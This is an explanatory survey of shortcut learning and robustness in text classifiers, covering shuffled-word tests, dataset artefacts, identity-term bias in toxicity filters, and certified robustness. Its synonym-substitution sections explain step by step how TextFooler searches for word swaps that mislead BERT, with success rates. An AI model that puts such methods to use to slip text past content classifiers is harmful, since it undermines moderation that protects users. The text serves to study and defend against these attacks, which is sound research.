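If a classifier relies on a few strongly predictive words, changing the word order should have little effect on its answers. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Out of Order* with BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They used tasks from GLUE, a set of language benchmarks on which several models had already outscored people. For each task, they kept only examples that the model had labelled correctly, balanced the two labels, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. They also tried swapping just two nouns, a milder change. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct.

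| Task | All words shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| RTE (does one text support the other?) | 75.7 | 85.9 |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 83.2 | 86.9 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 83.9 | 96.5 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 84.0 | 97.8 |
| QNLI (does the sentence answer the question?) | 89.4 | 94.3 |

Accuracy on scrambled sentences should have dropped to about 50% if a task required word order, but it did so only on CoLA. The models could detect scrambled sentences when the task was about grammar, whereas the other tasks mostly did not require it.

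A film review that contains "thrilling" is probably positive whatever order its words are in, and a person given the scrambled version would also call it positive. The models' answers on pairs of texts are harder to defend. When Pham and colleagues scrambled one of two questions into nonsense, a model that had labelled the pair as duplicates often kept that label, although it could have answered "not duplicate".

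Pham and colleagues also found a likely cause of the results for sentence pairs. Transformers like BERT compare tokens in components called attention heads, and RoBERTa has 144 of them. Fifteen of these mostly matched similar words in the question and the answer, such as "manage" and "managed", regardless of their position. When the researchers switched off those 15 heads, accuracy on QNLI examples that the model had labelled correctly fell from 100% to 75.5%. Switching off 15 random heads lowered it only to 97.0%. This supports the suspicion that word overlap helped BERT with Wu and colleagues' scrambled sentence pairs.

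Their claim that one word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of SST-2 examples has weaker support. They estimated how much each word contributed to the model's answer, then looked up the most important word in each sentence in a dictionary of positive and negative words. A positive top word always came with a positive label, and a negative one came with a negative label 94.4% of the time. But the dictionary contained only 57% of the top words, and they examined only the roughly 65% of examples that had survived five shuffles, so the direct evidence covers about 37% of the data. They also used the model's answer to choose the word, whereas a classifier that used only the dictionary would have to choose it without that answer.

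Pretraining again made some difference in *ShufText* by Taware, Varat and colleagues (2021). When classifying questions into six types, BERT kept 66.5% of its correct answers after the words were shuffled, compared with 94.2% for an LSTM without pretraining. When Taware and colleagues added shuffled sentences to the film-review training data as a third label, BERT recognised 98.0% of new shuffled sentences and the LSTM only 33.1%. BERT's accuracy on normal reviews fell only slightly, from 92.5% to 91.9%. BERT was therefore able to use word order, but had ignored it because the original training didn't require it.

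Making a model more sensitive to word order doesn't necessarily make it better at its task. Pham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to detect sentences with two swapped words, then fine-tuned it on each task. Its accuracy on shuffled reviews fell from 84.3% to 77.0%, as intended, but its average accuracy on normal reviews also fell slightly, from 94.5% to 94.2%. The largest gain on any of the five tasks was 1 point, on RTE.

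### Cues that a dataset offers and cues that a model uses

Good results without the premise or without word order show that a dataset contains shortcuts. Findings differ on whether a model given the full text uses them.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three inference models scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The 21-point gap suggests some reliance, but a model that used only the same cues as the hypothesis-only classifier would get every hard example wrong, whereas this one usually labelled them correctly despite those cues.

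*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested more directly whether inference models ignore the premise. It used examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got right, with the premise rewritten so that the correct label changed. Models trained on both texts often changed their answers accordingly, despite a strong cue in the hypothesis. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) applied a similar test to more tasks and datasets, and to models that learned from examples in the prompt. It found that reliance on partial inputs depends on the task and the data, so the 2022 result doesn't hold everywhere.

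### When one word is good evidence

Many links between words and labels are reasonable. "Amazing" goes with positive reviews because people use it for praise, and a classifier that ignored it would perform worse. Gardner and colleagues nevertheless argue that any link between a single word and a label is spurious in a task that requires understanding language. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature alone gives any information about the label, and they want datasets to meet this condition.

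Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different links between words and labels alike. Suppose a dataset's reviewers like pizza, so that "pizza" and "amazing" both go with positive labels. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" keeps the label the same, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" does not. Other reviewers may well dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine a group that uses "amazing" as an insult. The link between "pizza" and positive labels is therefore much more likely to fail on new data.

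He also shows how unlikely it is that real text would meet the condition. Suppose that 90% of positive reviews have the form "is great" and 10% "isn't disappointing", while 80% of negative reviews have the form "is disappointing" and 20% "isn't great". With equally many reviews of each kind,

share of reviews with "great" that are positive = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82%

share of reviews with "isn't" that are negative = 0.2 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 67%

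Both shares are above 50% even though nobody was biased. To bring them down to 50%, people would have to write "isn't disappointing" as often as "is great", and any larger grammar would add more such conditions. Even if people met all of them, the label would still depend on the words, because swapping "great" for "disappointing" would reverse every review's label.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define two measures of how a word relates to a given label. The word's probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes when another fitting word replaces it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label changes that text's label to the given one. The name of a film's director scores low on both, so a classifier should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency,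 so a classifier needs it but shouldn't rely on it alone.

This makes words like "not" difficult to test. A tester can replace a director's name and check that the answer stays the same. But to check whether a classifier relies on "not" alone, the tester has to keep the word and change the rest, which may introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with word overlap, another cue that is necessary but not sufficient. For pairs with high overlap but no entailment, RoBERTa scored 56.2% on a special test set with unusual grammar and 93.6% on MultiNLI, which resembles its training data. Someone who saw only the lower score would probably blame overlap for errors caused by the grammar.

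Gardner and colleagues have a partial reply. They accept that using "amazing" is sensible for sorting reviews, but object to treating it as evidence of understanding. A dataset that a word counter can solve is a poor test of whether a model understands sentences, even if each word cue is legitimate. They also report that a subset of SNLI, which other researchers had selected because models' predictions on it were uncertain, contained far fewer suspicious words. Researchers already knew that training on that subset improved results on new data.

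Even a dataset in which no single word predicts the label wouldn't rule out shortcuts. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a four-line example in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and it would then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing all pairs as well would leave nothing to learn from these texts. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that people rely on default assumptions all the time, such as that someone who gets a gift is happy, and that a fully balanced dataset couldn't teach these.

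Eisenstein has the better argument about which links to remove. The z test is a good way to find candidates, but it treats "pizza" and "amazing" the same, and only someone who knows the task can tell them apart. He admits that his own criterion is also incomplete, because it can't explain why researchers worry when "not" is linked to a label but don't worry when "great" is.

### Identity terms in toxicity classifiers

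The clearest case of a harmful word cue comes from toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find insults and threats in comments. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon et al., 2018) examined one trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, because people often used it as an insult. Classifiers trained on such data tend to give high toxicity scores to harmless statements like "I am a gay man".

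To see how strong the cue is, suppose that there are 10,000 comments and 1,000 of them are toxic. Then 50 comments contain "gay" and 30 of those are toxic. The word raises the chance that a comment is toxic from 10% to 60%. With 10% in place of 50% as the expected share, Gardner and colleagues' test gives

z = (0.6 − 0.1) / √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50) ≈ 12

The classifier's ordinary accuracy would hardly reveal the problem. Only 20 of the 10,000 comments are harmless and contain the word, so mislabelling all of them would lower accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, and the harm would fall entirely on the people who wrote them.

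Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the identity terms until the terms were no more common in toxic comments than in others. In the example above, this would mean adding 250 harmless comments with "gay", so that 30 of 300, or 10%, are toxic. They reported less bias and no real loss of overall accuracy. This remedy requires a list of the affected terms, which is harder to make when the cue is a dialect, because a dialect consists of many words and constructions. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

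Deleting identity terms would cause a different problem, because "Lock up all gay people" and "Lock up all violent people" would become the same text. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, "gay" is irrelevant in "I am a gay man" but necessary in the threat.

### Which of two cues a model prefers

In the examples so far, the intended feature and the shortcut sometimes disagreed in the training data. When they always agree, the data can't determine which one a model learns, so the outcome depends on the model's own biases. In 2026, experimenters measured these biases in Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. They fine-tuned it to separate Spanish passages containing code from English passages of prose, without saying what the two groups were. Then they tested it on Spanish prose and English code. The model sorted these by language, not by whether they contained code.

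They repeated this with 37 features, which made 663 usable pairs, and gave each feature a number for its strength. The difference between two features' strengths predicts which one wins and by how much, as ratings do for chess players. When they estimated the strengths without a given pair, they predicted that pair's winner correctly 92.4% of the time.

Visible properties of the whole text, such as its language or the use of digits in place of letters, were among the strongest features. Whether the passage contained lies or harmful advice was among the weakest. Fine-tuning was also surprisingly sensitive to small planted marks, including a single occurrence of the word "walnut". In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, harmful advice became a more competitive feature, and lying gained less.

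The model had roughly the same preferences when it learned only from examples in the prompt, but they were about six times weaker. The small model could barely do the task this way, so this result is weak evidence about how current large models classify from a prompt.

When the experimenters named the weaker feature in the instruction during fine-tuning, the model usually relied on it more. Naming the feature didn't help when they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, like the last step in BERT. A developer who is fine-tuning a model and knows which feature matters should therefore name it in the prompt.

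These results are tentative because a language model wrote most of the passages, AI systems did much of the programming, and the experimenter thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong. The perfect link between the two features is also artificial. Most real datasets contain a few examples that break the link, and these can change the outcome.

### Adding examples that break the link

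The same experiments tested a remedy of this kind by training the model on one of the mixed groups, such as English code, in addition to Spanish code and English prose. The labels for the mixed group were based on the intended feature. In 69% of the pairs, the model then labelled the remaining mixed group correctly. The remedy usually failed when the shortcut was much stronger than the intended feature, and most of the failures involved features such as lying. The number of these counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data.

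Researchers can produce counterexamples for real datasets, called counterfactual data, by asking people to edit existing texts. The method resembles making contrast sets, except that the edited texts go into the training data. Gardner and colleagues found that, under strong simplifying assumptions, such edits remove single-word cues if the label changes about half the time for each word edited. If every edit reverses the label, editors replace "amazing" with "awful" whenever they turn praise into criticism, and the new texts have the same cues as the old ones.

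They tested this on two sets of edited texts. In BoolQ, the median word had a 43% chance of appearing in an edit that changed the label, and nearly all the suspicious words disappeared from the edited questions. In IMDb reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many word cues as the originals.

The IMDb edits may, however, have succeeded by Eisenstein's standard. Any word that an editor leaves alone, such as an actor's name, occurs equally often with both labels in the combined data and so stops being a cue. Editors mostly replace the words that express the opinion, which a sentiment classifier should use.

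It is less clear that training on edited texts makes classifiers better on new data. Huang, Liu and Bowman found in 2020 that classifiers trained on SNLI with counterfactual examples generalised no better than those trained on SNLI without them. One possible reason is that editors have habits too, and may introduce new artefacts while removing old ones.

Removing examples can have the same side effect. Gururangan and colleagues considered dropping the easy examples from SNLI but saw that this could create new cues. If someone removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction. Joshi and colleagues found that balancing the data works well for irrelevant features, but for necessary ones like "not" it doesn't make a model equally accurate on examples with and without the word.

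### Masking the words

If the misleading words are known, the simplest remedy is to delete them. This worked very well on a dataset of short professional biographies. Marks and colleagues used the same dataset in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) to test a method called SHIFT. They trained a linear probe to tell nurses from professors on data in which gender matched profession perfectly. The probe scored only 63% on balanced data because it had partly learned gender. SHIFT breaks a language model's internal numbers into interpretable features, and a person then switches off those that relate to gender. After this step and some further training, the probe reached 93%, the same as a probe trained on balanced data.

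A later check in 2025 reached the same level without SHIFT. The experimenters deleted pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a new probe, which scored 93.7% on balanced data. That probe used an earlier layer of the model, and the score with the original layer was 86.5%. When they repeated SHIFT without the further training, switching off only the 10 features closest to the input words gave 85.6%, almost as much as the 88.5% from switching off all 55.

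Success on this dataset therefore required little more than finding a few words. SHIFT may still be useful for cues that no list of words can capture, but this can't be shown with the biographies. Any debiasing method tested on a word cue should be compared with deleting the words, which takes almost no effort.

In 2021, Moon and colleagues introduced MASKER, a training method that uses masking when nobody knows the misleading words in advance. It identifies the words a classifier relies on most, then trains the model to predict these keywords from the rest of the text and to give an uncertain answer when given the keywords without their context. Moon and colleagues reported that this improved accuracy on texts from other sources and helped classifiers recognise texts that belonged to none of their labels, without lowering ordinary accuracy.

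MASKER doesn't distinguish misleading keywords from legitimate ones, so it also discourages confident predictions based on "thrilling" alone. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for film reviews. Neither kind of masking helps much when the cue is spread over the whole text, as in the Spanish passages, where removing every Spanish word would leave hardly anything to classify.

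## Replacing words with synonyms

A classifier that relies on one word can change its label when a synonym replaces that word, even if the text's meaning stays the same. The classifier represents words as embeddings, and synonyms usually have slightly different ones. This difference is most likely to change the label when the text lies close to the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different labels.

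### How a synonym crosses the boundary

Suppose a classifier of film reviews uses embeddings of only two numbers, x and y. In "The film was moving", only the last word affects its score:

s = 3x − 4y

The label is "positive" if s is above 0, so the boundary is the line where 3x equals 4y. A word's distance from that line is the size of its score divided by 5, because √(3² + 4²) = 5.

| Last word | Embedding | Score | Probability of "positive" | Distance to the boundary |
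|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving | (0.60, 0.40) | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| touching | (0.55, 0.45) | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| thrilling | (0.90, 0.10) | 2.30 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| exciting | (0.85, 0.15) | 1.95 | 0.88 | 0.39 |

Replacing "moving" with "touching" lowers the score by 0.35, as does replacing "thrilling" with "exciting", and the words in each pair are about 0.07 apart. Only the first substitution changes the label, because "moving" was already near the boundary. If many words contribute to the score, seven substitutions of this size also move a text that starts at 2.30 across the boundary.

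*Geometry matters* (Datta, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) ranks texts by how much a tiny shift in the embeddings can change a classifier's probabilities. The measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. For the toy classifier it equals 25 × p × (1 − p), which is 6.2 for "moving" and 2.1 for "thrilling". Some film reviews with high values changed label after one word was replaced with a synonym or a name was changed. A negative review with a very low value kept its label even after "best" replaced "worst" and "brilliantly" replaced "poorly". That review also called the film a "turkey", so the label may still have been right, but a classifier that keeps its label when words are replaced with synonyms can also keep it when they are replaced with antonyms.

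### Searching for the worst substitution

The best-known program that searches for label-changing synonyms is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs only the probabilities that a classifier outputs, and it handles one text at a time:

1. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how much the deletion lowers the probability of the correct label. It skips function words.
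2. For the top-ranked word, it proposes up to 50 neighbours from a set of embeddings designed to put synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
3. It drops candidates with a different part of speech. It also drops those that change the sentence too much, according to a separate model that compares sentence meanings.
4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, it picks the one that best preserves the sentence's meaning and stops. Otherwise it picks the candidate that lowers the probability most and moves on to the next word.

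In one film review, the program replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed the label an LSTM gave the review. The table gives the results for fine-tuned BERT.

| Dataset | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes (one-sentence film reviews) | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7% |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1% |
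| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 97.0 | 6.6 | 13.9% |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0% |

The scores after the search are far below chance because the program keeps searching until the classifier makes a mistake. They are the share of texts that BERT labelled correctly and for which the search found no misleading version. Pretraining gave BERT only a little protection. By comparison, an LSTM's accuracy on IMDB fell from 89.8% to 0.3%.

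In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) compared the words TextFooler replaced with the words it put in their place. On AG News, the original words occurred a median of 736 times in BERT's fine-tuning data and the replacements only 18 times, so BERT had learned little about how the replacements relate to the topics. Of the original words, 67% were most typical of texts with the correct label, compared with 25% of the replacements, which is about what randomly chosen words would give with four topics. TextFooler therefore seems to work mainly by removing evidence for the correct topic, and less by adding words that point to a wrong one.

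### Random substitution does much less damage

A text with ten replaceable words and four synonyms for each has 5¹⁰ versions, or almost 10 million. Suppose a classifier mislabels one in a thousand of them. A version picked at random will get the right label 99.9% of the time, but a search could find any of the nearly 10,000 mislabeled versions.

In an experiment by Hauser and colleagues, random replacement lowered BERT's accuracy far less than TextFooler's search did. They made eight copies of each text, replaced 40% of the words in each copy with random neighbours (leaving out function words), and added up BERT's scores for the copies. Accuracy fell from 94.6% to 87.9% on AG News and from 97.3% to 94.5% on Yelp. TextFooler succeeded on 85.0% of the AG News texts and 90.5% of the Yelp texts that BERT had labelled correctly, which leaves an accuracy of about 14% and 9%. The search therefore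 lowered accuracy by about 80 and 88 percentage points, compared with 7 and 3 for random replacement. A single random copy would probably do worse than eight combined, since adding up the scores cancels some errors.

In a test that falls between these two, Jin and colleagues picked the words to replace at random but still used the most damaging synonym for each. BERT then scored 80.8% on AG News and 68.3% on Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 12.5% and 11.5% after TextFooler's full search. Most of TextFooler's effect thus depends on finding the few words that matter most to the classifier.

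Random replacement is the better guide to everyday errors, because people who write reviews don't search for the synonym that will confuse a classifier. Searching for that synonym is more useful for finding out whether the classifier has learned the right rule.

Comparable measurements for large language models used as classifiers are hard to find. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) reports a related test on detecting AI-written text, in which random words were replaced with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Accuracy fell gradually as more words were replaced, and more sharply when whole sentences were paraphrased. The gradual decline is consistent with the small effect of random replacement on BERT, but the test does not estimate how often a prompted model would fail if someone searched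 for the synonyms most likely to cause errors.

### Whether the replacements are synonyms

The main objection to these results is that many of the replacements aren't synonyms. Jin and colleagues asked people to label altered film reviews, and 92% of the labels matched those of the originals. The judges also rated the altered reviews' similarity to the originals at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. But two texts that differ by a few words look similar even if those words reverse the meaning.

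In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the word changes preserved a text's meaning. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, where 3 means "not sure" and 4 means "agree". In one review, "riveting" had become "baffling" and "ride" had become "motorbike". A grammar checker found that half of TextFooler's texts had more errors than the originals.

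Replacing a word with a synonym from a dictionary can still change a sentence's meaning, because most words have several senses. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend" in some sentences, but not in "I highly recommend it". In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) checked 26,600 replacements made by a program that takes its candidates from WordNet. Only 20% were synonyms in the right sense, and 75% were synonyms in some other sense. In the kind of embeddings that TextFooler uses, a word's 30 nearest neighbours included on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. These counts are probably somewhat too low, because WordNet may omit some synonyms and the program used to identify each word's sense may make mistakes.

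Hauser and colleagues estimated how many altered texts contain only acceptable replacements. Let q be the share of single replacements that people accept, and p(i) the share of altered texts with i replacements. If the replacements are independent,

share of acceptable texts = p(1) × q + p(2) × q² + p(3) × q³ + …

For 24% of TextFooler's replacements, people at least somewhat agreed that the meaning was preserved. A text with one replacement therefore has a 24% chance of being acceptable, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. Overall, an estimated share of about 4% of TextFooler's texts were acceptable, and the other three programs tested did worse.

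### Stricter filters

Morris and colleagues raised the required similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. They also raised the required similarity between sentences to 0.98 and rejected texts with new grammatical errors. People then agreed on average that the altered reviews preserved the meaning. The success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp, and from 86.6% to 10.6% on Rotten Tomatoes. The word similarity requirement had the largest effect, and without it, success on Yelp rose to 74.6%.

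Hauser and colleagues also found that TextFooler compares each new version of a sentence with the previous one, so the text can drift a little further from the original at every step. The table shows how often the search succeeded after they corrected this and then tightened the filters.

| Filter | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler as published | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Same thresholds, but compared with the original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |
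| Word similarity of at least 0.7, sentence similarity of at least 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Word similarity of at least 0.8, sentence similarity of at least 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Most of the measured brittleness thus disappears when replacements have to be close in meaning. However, a replacement can test a classifier without preserving the full meaning, as long as the correct label stays the same. "Gargantuan character interaction", one of TextFooler's versions of "Great character interaction", is bad English, but many readers would still take it as praise.

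The largest human study supports this distinction. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people altered texts from nine programs, and every altered text had misled a classifier. Participants gave the correct label to 85.9% of TextFooler's texts and 88.8% of unaltered ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they noticed the odd wording, and suspected that a computer had altered 61.5% of TextFooler's texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

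BAE and CLARE did much worse. Participants correctly labelled only 55.4% of their texts, while guessing would give about 50%. Both take replacements from a language model that predicts which words fit a gap, and "good" and "bad" fit equally well in "The film was …".

The published success rates overstate how easily ordinary synonyms mislead BERT, since many of the altered texts are ones nobody would write. But the strict filters probably make the rates too low, because they reject many texts whose sentiment people can still recognise but BERT can't. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested only sentiment, in texts of up to 50 words. Such replacements may change the correct answer more often when a label depends on finer distinctions, as in moral judgement.

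### Training on substitutions

One remedy is to add altered texts to the training data with their original labels. Jin and colleagues did this with TextFooler's output for Rotten Tomatoes. When they ran TextFooler again to find new replacements, the retrained BERT's accuracy was 18.7%, up from 11.5%. Morris and colleagues tried the same on that dataset and found no significant improvement, averaged over five training runs. Training on TextFooler's texts also slightly lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews, but training on texts from their stricter version of TextFooler did not.

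Hauser and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training BERT. The simplest replaces the words that influence the classifier most with random neighbours, preferring the more distant ones. The one that takes the most computation keeps generating new misleading texts as the classifier changes. In each cell, the first number is for AG News and the second for Yelp.

| Training data | Ordinary accuracy | TextFooler's success rate | Training time in hours |
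|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 94.6 / 97.3 | 85.0 / 90.5 | 0.3 / 0.5 |
| With random neighbours | 94.8 / 97.1 | 52.4 / 29.8 | 5.6 / 9.1 |
| With TextFooler's texts, collected beforehand | 94.3 / 96.7 | 56.2 / 95.1 | 45 / 57 |
| With misleading texts generated throughout training | 92.8 / 95.9 | 34.5 / 59.5 | 160 / 108 |

Training on random neighbours helped a lot and hardly affected ordinary accuracy, which suggests that BERT was brittle partly because it had too little training on the replacement words. Generating misleading texts throughout training worked better on AG News but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.7 points. Its result on Yelp was weaker, possibly because Hauser and colleagues stopped training early to save computing time.

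Hauser and colleagues combined the random-neighbour training with the eight random copies described earlier, which lowered TextFooler's success further, to about 4% on both datasets. Ordinary accuracy was 93.8% on AG News and 96.6% on Yelp. But TextFooler had searched for texts that misled the classifier when it ran without the copies. They acknowledge that a search aimed at the whole system might succeed more often.

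### Guarantees

Training on substitutions makes misleading versions harder to find but can't show that none exist. A guarantee, usually called certified robustness, would do that. If f(x) is the label of text x, and S(x) is the set of all texts that permitted substitutions can produce from x, the guarantee is

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x)

Checking every version is impossible when there are millions of them, so researchers calculate limits on the score instead. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, draws a box around the embeddings of a word and its permitted substitutes. In the toy classifier, suppose that the substitutes for "thrilling" are "exciting" and "gripping", and that "gripping" has the embedding (0.80, 0.05). For the three words, x lies between 0.80 and 0.90, and y lies between 0.05 and 0.15. The score can't be lower than

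3 × 0.80 − 4 × 0.15 = 1.8

This is above 0, so none of these words can change the label. With ten replaceable words, the method needs ten boxes instead of millions of texts.

However, the limits are too cautious. They allow a score of 1.8, but the lowest actual score among the three words is 1.95, for "exciting". This excess caution grows from layer to layer. Suppose the next layer subtracts two numbers that both equal the score. Their difference is always 0, but the method treats them as independent numbers between 1.8 and 2.5, and so gives a range of −0.7 to 0.7 for the difference. In a network as deep as BERT, the final range can easily include both labels even when no substitution changes the answer, in which case the calculation proves nothing. Hauser and colleagues wrote in 2021 that interval methods did not yet scale to large models and datasets.

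### The maximal safe radius

Another approach measures the maximal safe radius, which is how far an embedding can move before the label changes. In the toy classifier, this radius is 0.04 for "moving" and 0.46 for "thrilling". An exact calculation is impractical for a real neural network, so La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) calculated a lower and an upper limit in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*.

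The lower limit on the true radius comes from a refinement of the interval method that encloses each step of the network between two straight lines. Any substitute within this lower limit is certain to leave the label unchanged. The upper limit comes from a search for an actual replacement that changes the label.

For some IMDB reviews and a small convolutional network, the lower limit was larger than the whole embedding space, which proves that replacing any single word, with a synonym or any other word, could not change the label. This is sensible for a long review with many signs of the writer's opinion, but it would be a fault in "The film was thrilling", where one word should decide the label. The proof also covers only one replacement at a time, while TextFooler replaced about 13 words in an average IMDB review.

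The guarantees weakened quickly as the embeddings grew. On film reviews from SST, the average lower limit was 28% of the greatest possible distance with embeddings of 5 numbers, 2.3% with 25, and 0.2% with 100. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that classifiers with larger embeddings are more fragile, and report that their search showed the same trend. Part of the fall may also be because the limits are looser for larger embeddings.

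The gap between the two limits was also wide. On the same dataset, with embeddings of 50 numbers, the lower limit averaged 0.7% of the greatest distance and the upper limit 65%. The upper average is somewhat inflated because it counts the greatest distance whenever the search found no harmful replacement. Even so, most replacements fell in the region where the method could neither prove safety nor show an error. The models tested were small convolutional networks and LSTMs with embeddings of at most 100 numbers. BERT's 768 numbers and more complicated layers would make useful limits much harder to obtain.

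More recent work, including *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026), still aims to guarantee that the label stays the same for every combination of substitutes. Both papers define a word's permitted substitutes as its nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Chiang and Lee's counts suggest that such a set can consist mostly of words that aren't synonyms, while the guarantee doesn't cover true synonyms further away.

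### Training for a guarantee

Certified training reduces both the error on each example and the largest error that the limits allow, until every point in the box gets the correct label.

Guaranteeing a label for a whole box can force a classifier to make mistakes on ordinary text. Suppose the box for "moving" also has to include "touching" and "emotional", with "emotional" at (0.50, 0.38). The box then covers x from 0.50 to 0.60 and y from 0.38 to 0.45. If the embedding of "sappy" is (0.52, 0.44), it lies inside the box, although nobody listed it as a synonym. The original toy classifier correctly labels "The film was sappy" negative, with a score of −0.20, but any classifier with a guarantee for the whole box must label it positive.

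A guarantee takes less computation if all the words in a group of synonyms have the same embedding, because exchanging them then can't affect the score. Hauser and colleagues describe a method of this kind as effective, but note that it limits what the network can express. For example, if "cheap" and "inexpensive" shared an embedding, the classifier could no longer tell a complaint about cheap special effects from a neutral remark about their cost.

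## Words absent from the training data

TextFooler often misled BERT with words that were rare in the fine-tuning data, but most of those words had probably appeared in BERT's pretraining data. The problem is harder when a word is rare in or absent from all of a model's training data.

A model has a good embedding for a word that is missing only from its fine-tuning data, like "pocketed" in the wallet example. If the word was also rare in pretraining, its embedding is poor, or the model has to build it from pieces that seldom appeared together. If people coined the word after pretraining ended, the model can use only its spelling and the surrounding text.

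An old word with a new meaning can be harder for a model to handle than a new word, because the model's embedding for it reflects the old meaning. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", a word for a kind of ham that is now also a political insult.

### One new word in three designs

Suppose people start to say "giftnapped", by analogy with "kidnapped", for stealing a present before its recipient opens it. A classifier of moral judgements trained before the word came into use is then given "He giftnapped the parcel" to label. The classifier's design determines how the new word is represented in its input.

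| Design | Input for "giftnapped" | What the input suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word list | One "unknown" symbol | Nothing that separates it from other unlisted words |
| Word pieces | "gift", "nap", "ped" | A present and a short sleep |
| Characters or bytes | Ten letters | A likeness to "kidnapped", but also to "napped" |

A model with a fixed word list can learn something about the "unknown" symbol if the developer also replaced rare words with it during training. The symbol then represents the average rare word. If rare words are more common in examples labelled "wrong", every new word counts as slight evidence of wrongdoing.

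BERT's tokenizer takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then repeats this on the rest. The split in the table assumes that the vocabulary contains those three pieces and no longer ones that match. If "kidnapped" is a single token, it shares no piece with "giftnapped", so the model loses the most useful clue. The model's layers can still correct what the pieces suggest if the rest of the sentence is informative, but "He" and "the parcel" don't help much.

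This also happens with real words. *NEO-BENCH* (Zheng, Ritter and Xu, 2024) gives an example in which a model translated "doomscrolling" (reading negative news online for too long) into Chinese as something like "doom rolling".

Character and byte models never encounter an unknown symbol and can use any similarity in spelling, but they have to learn what words mean from single letters, and they read ten units here instead of three. The evidence for letter-based input is mixed. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) cites a 2020 comparison in which fastText, which uses short letter sequences, did worse on most tests than a program with one embedding per whole word, but better on words with missing letters. It also cites a study in which a network that reads letters and corrects spelling made a sentiment classifier more resistant to misspellings. Both results concern misspelled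 known words, so they don't show how well such designs handle coined ones.

### When context makes up for damaged spelling

A misspelled word can be as unfamiliar as a new one to a model that splits words into subword tokens. If "person" is a single token, the tokens for "peorsn" have no connection to it. Sperduti and Moreo studied how much context can make up for this. They kept the first and last letters of each word and sorted the others alphabetically, so that "embedding" became "ebddeimng". In a stricter version, they sorted all the letters.

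Sorting makes some words identical, such as "form" and "from". In the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words of English, this affected only 0.1% of the distinct words in the milder version and 1.3% in the stricter one. Sperduti and Moreo conclude that such collisions are relatively rare. That is true of the list of words but not of the text, at least in the stricter version. There, the 13,904 affected words occurred 2,567 times each on average, and

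13,904 × 2,567 = 35.7 million

which is over a third of the corpus.

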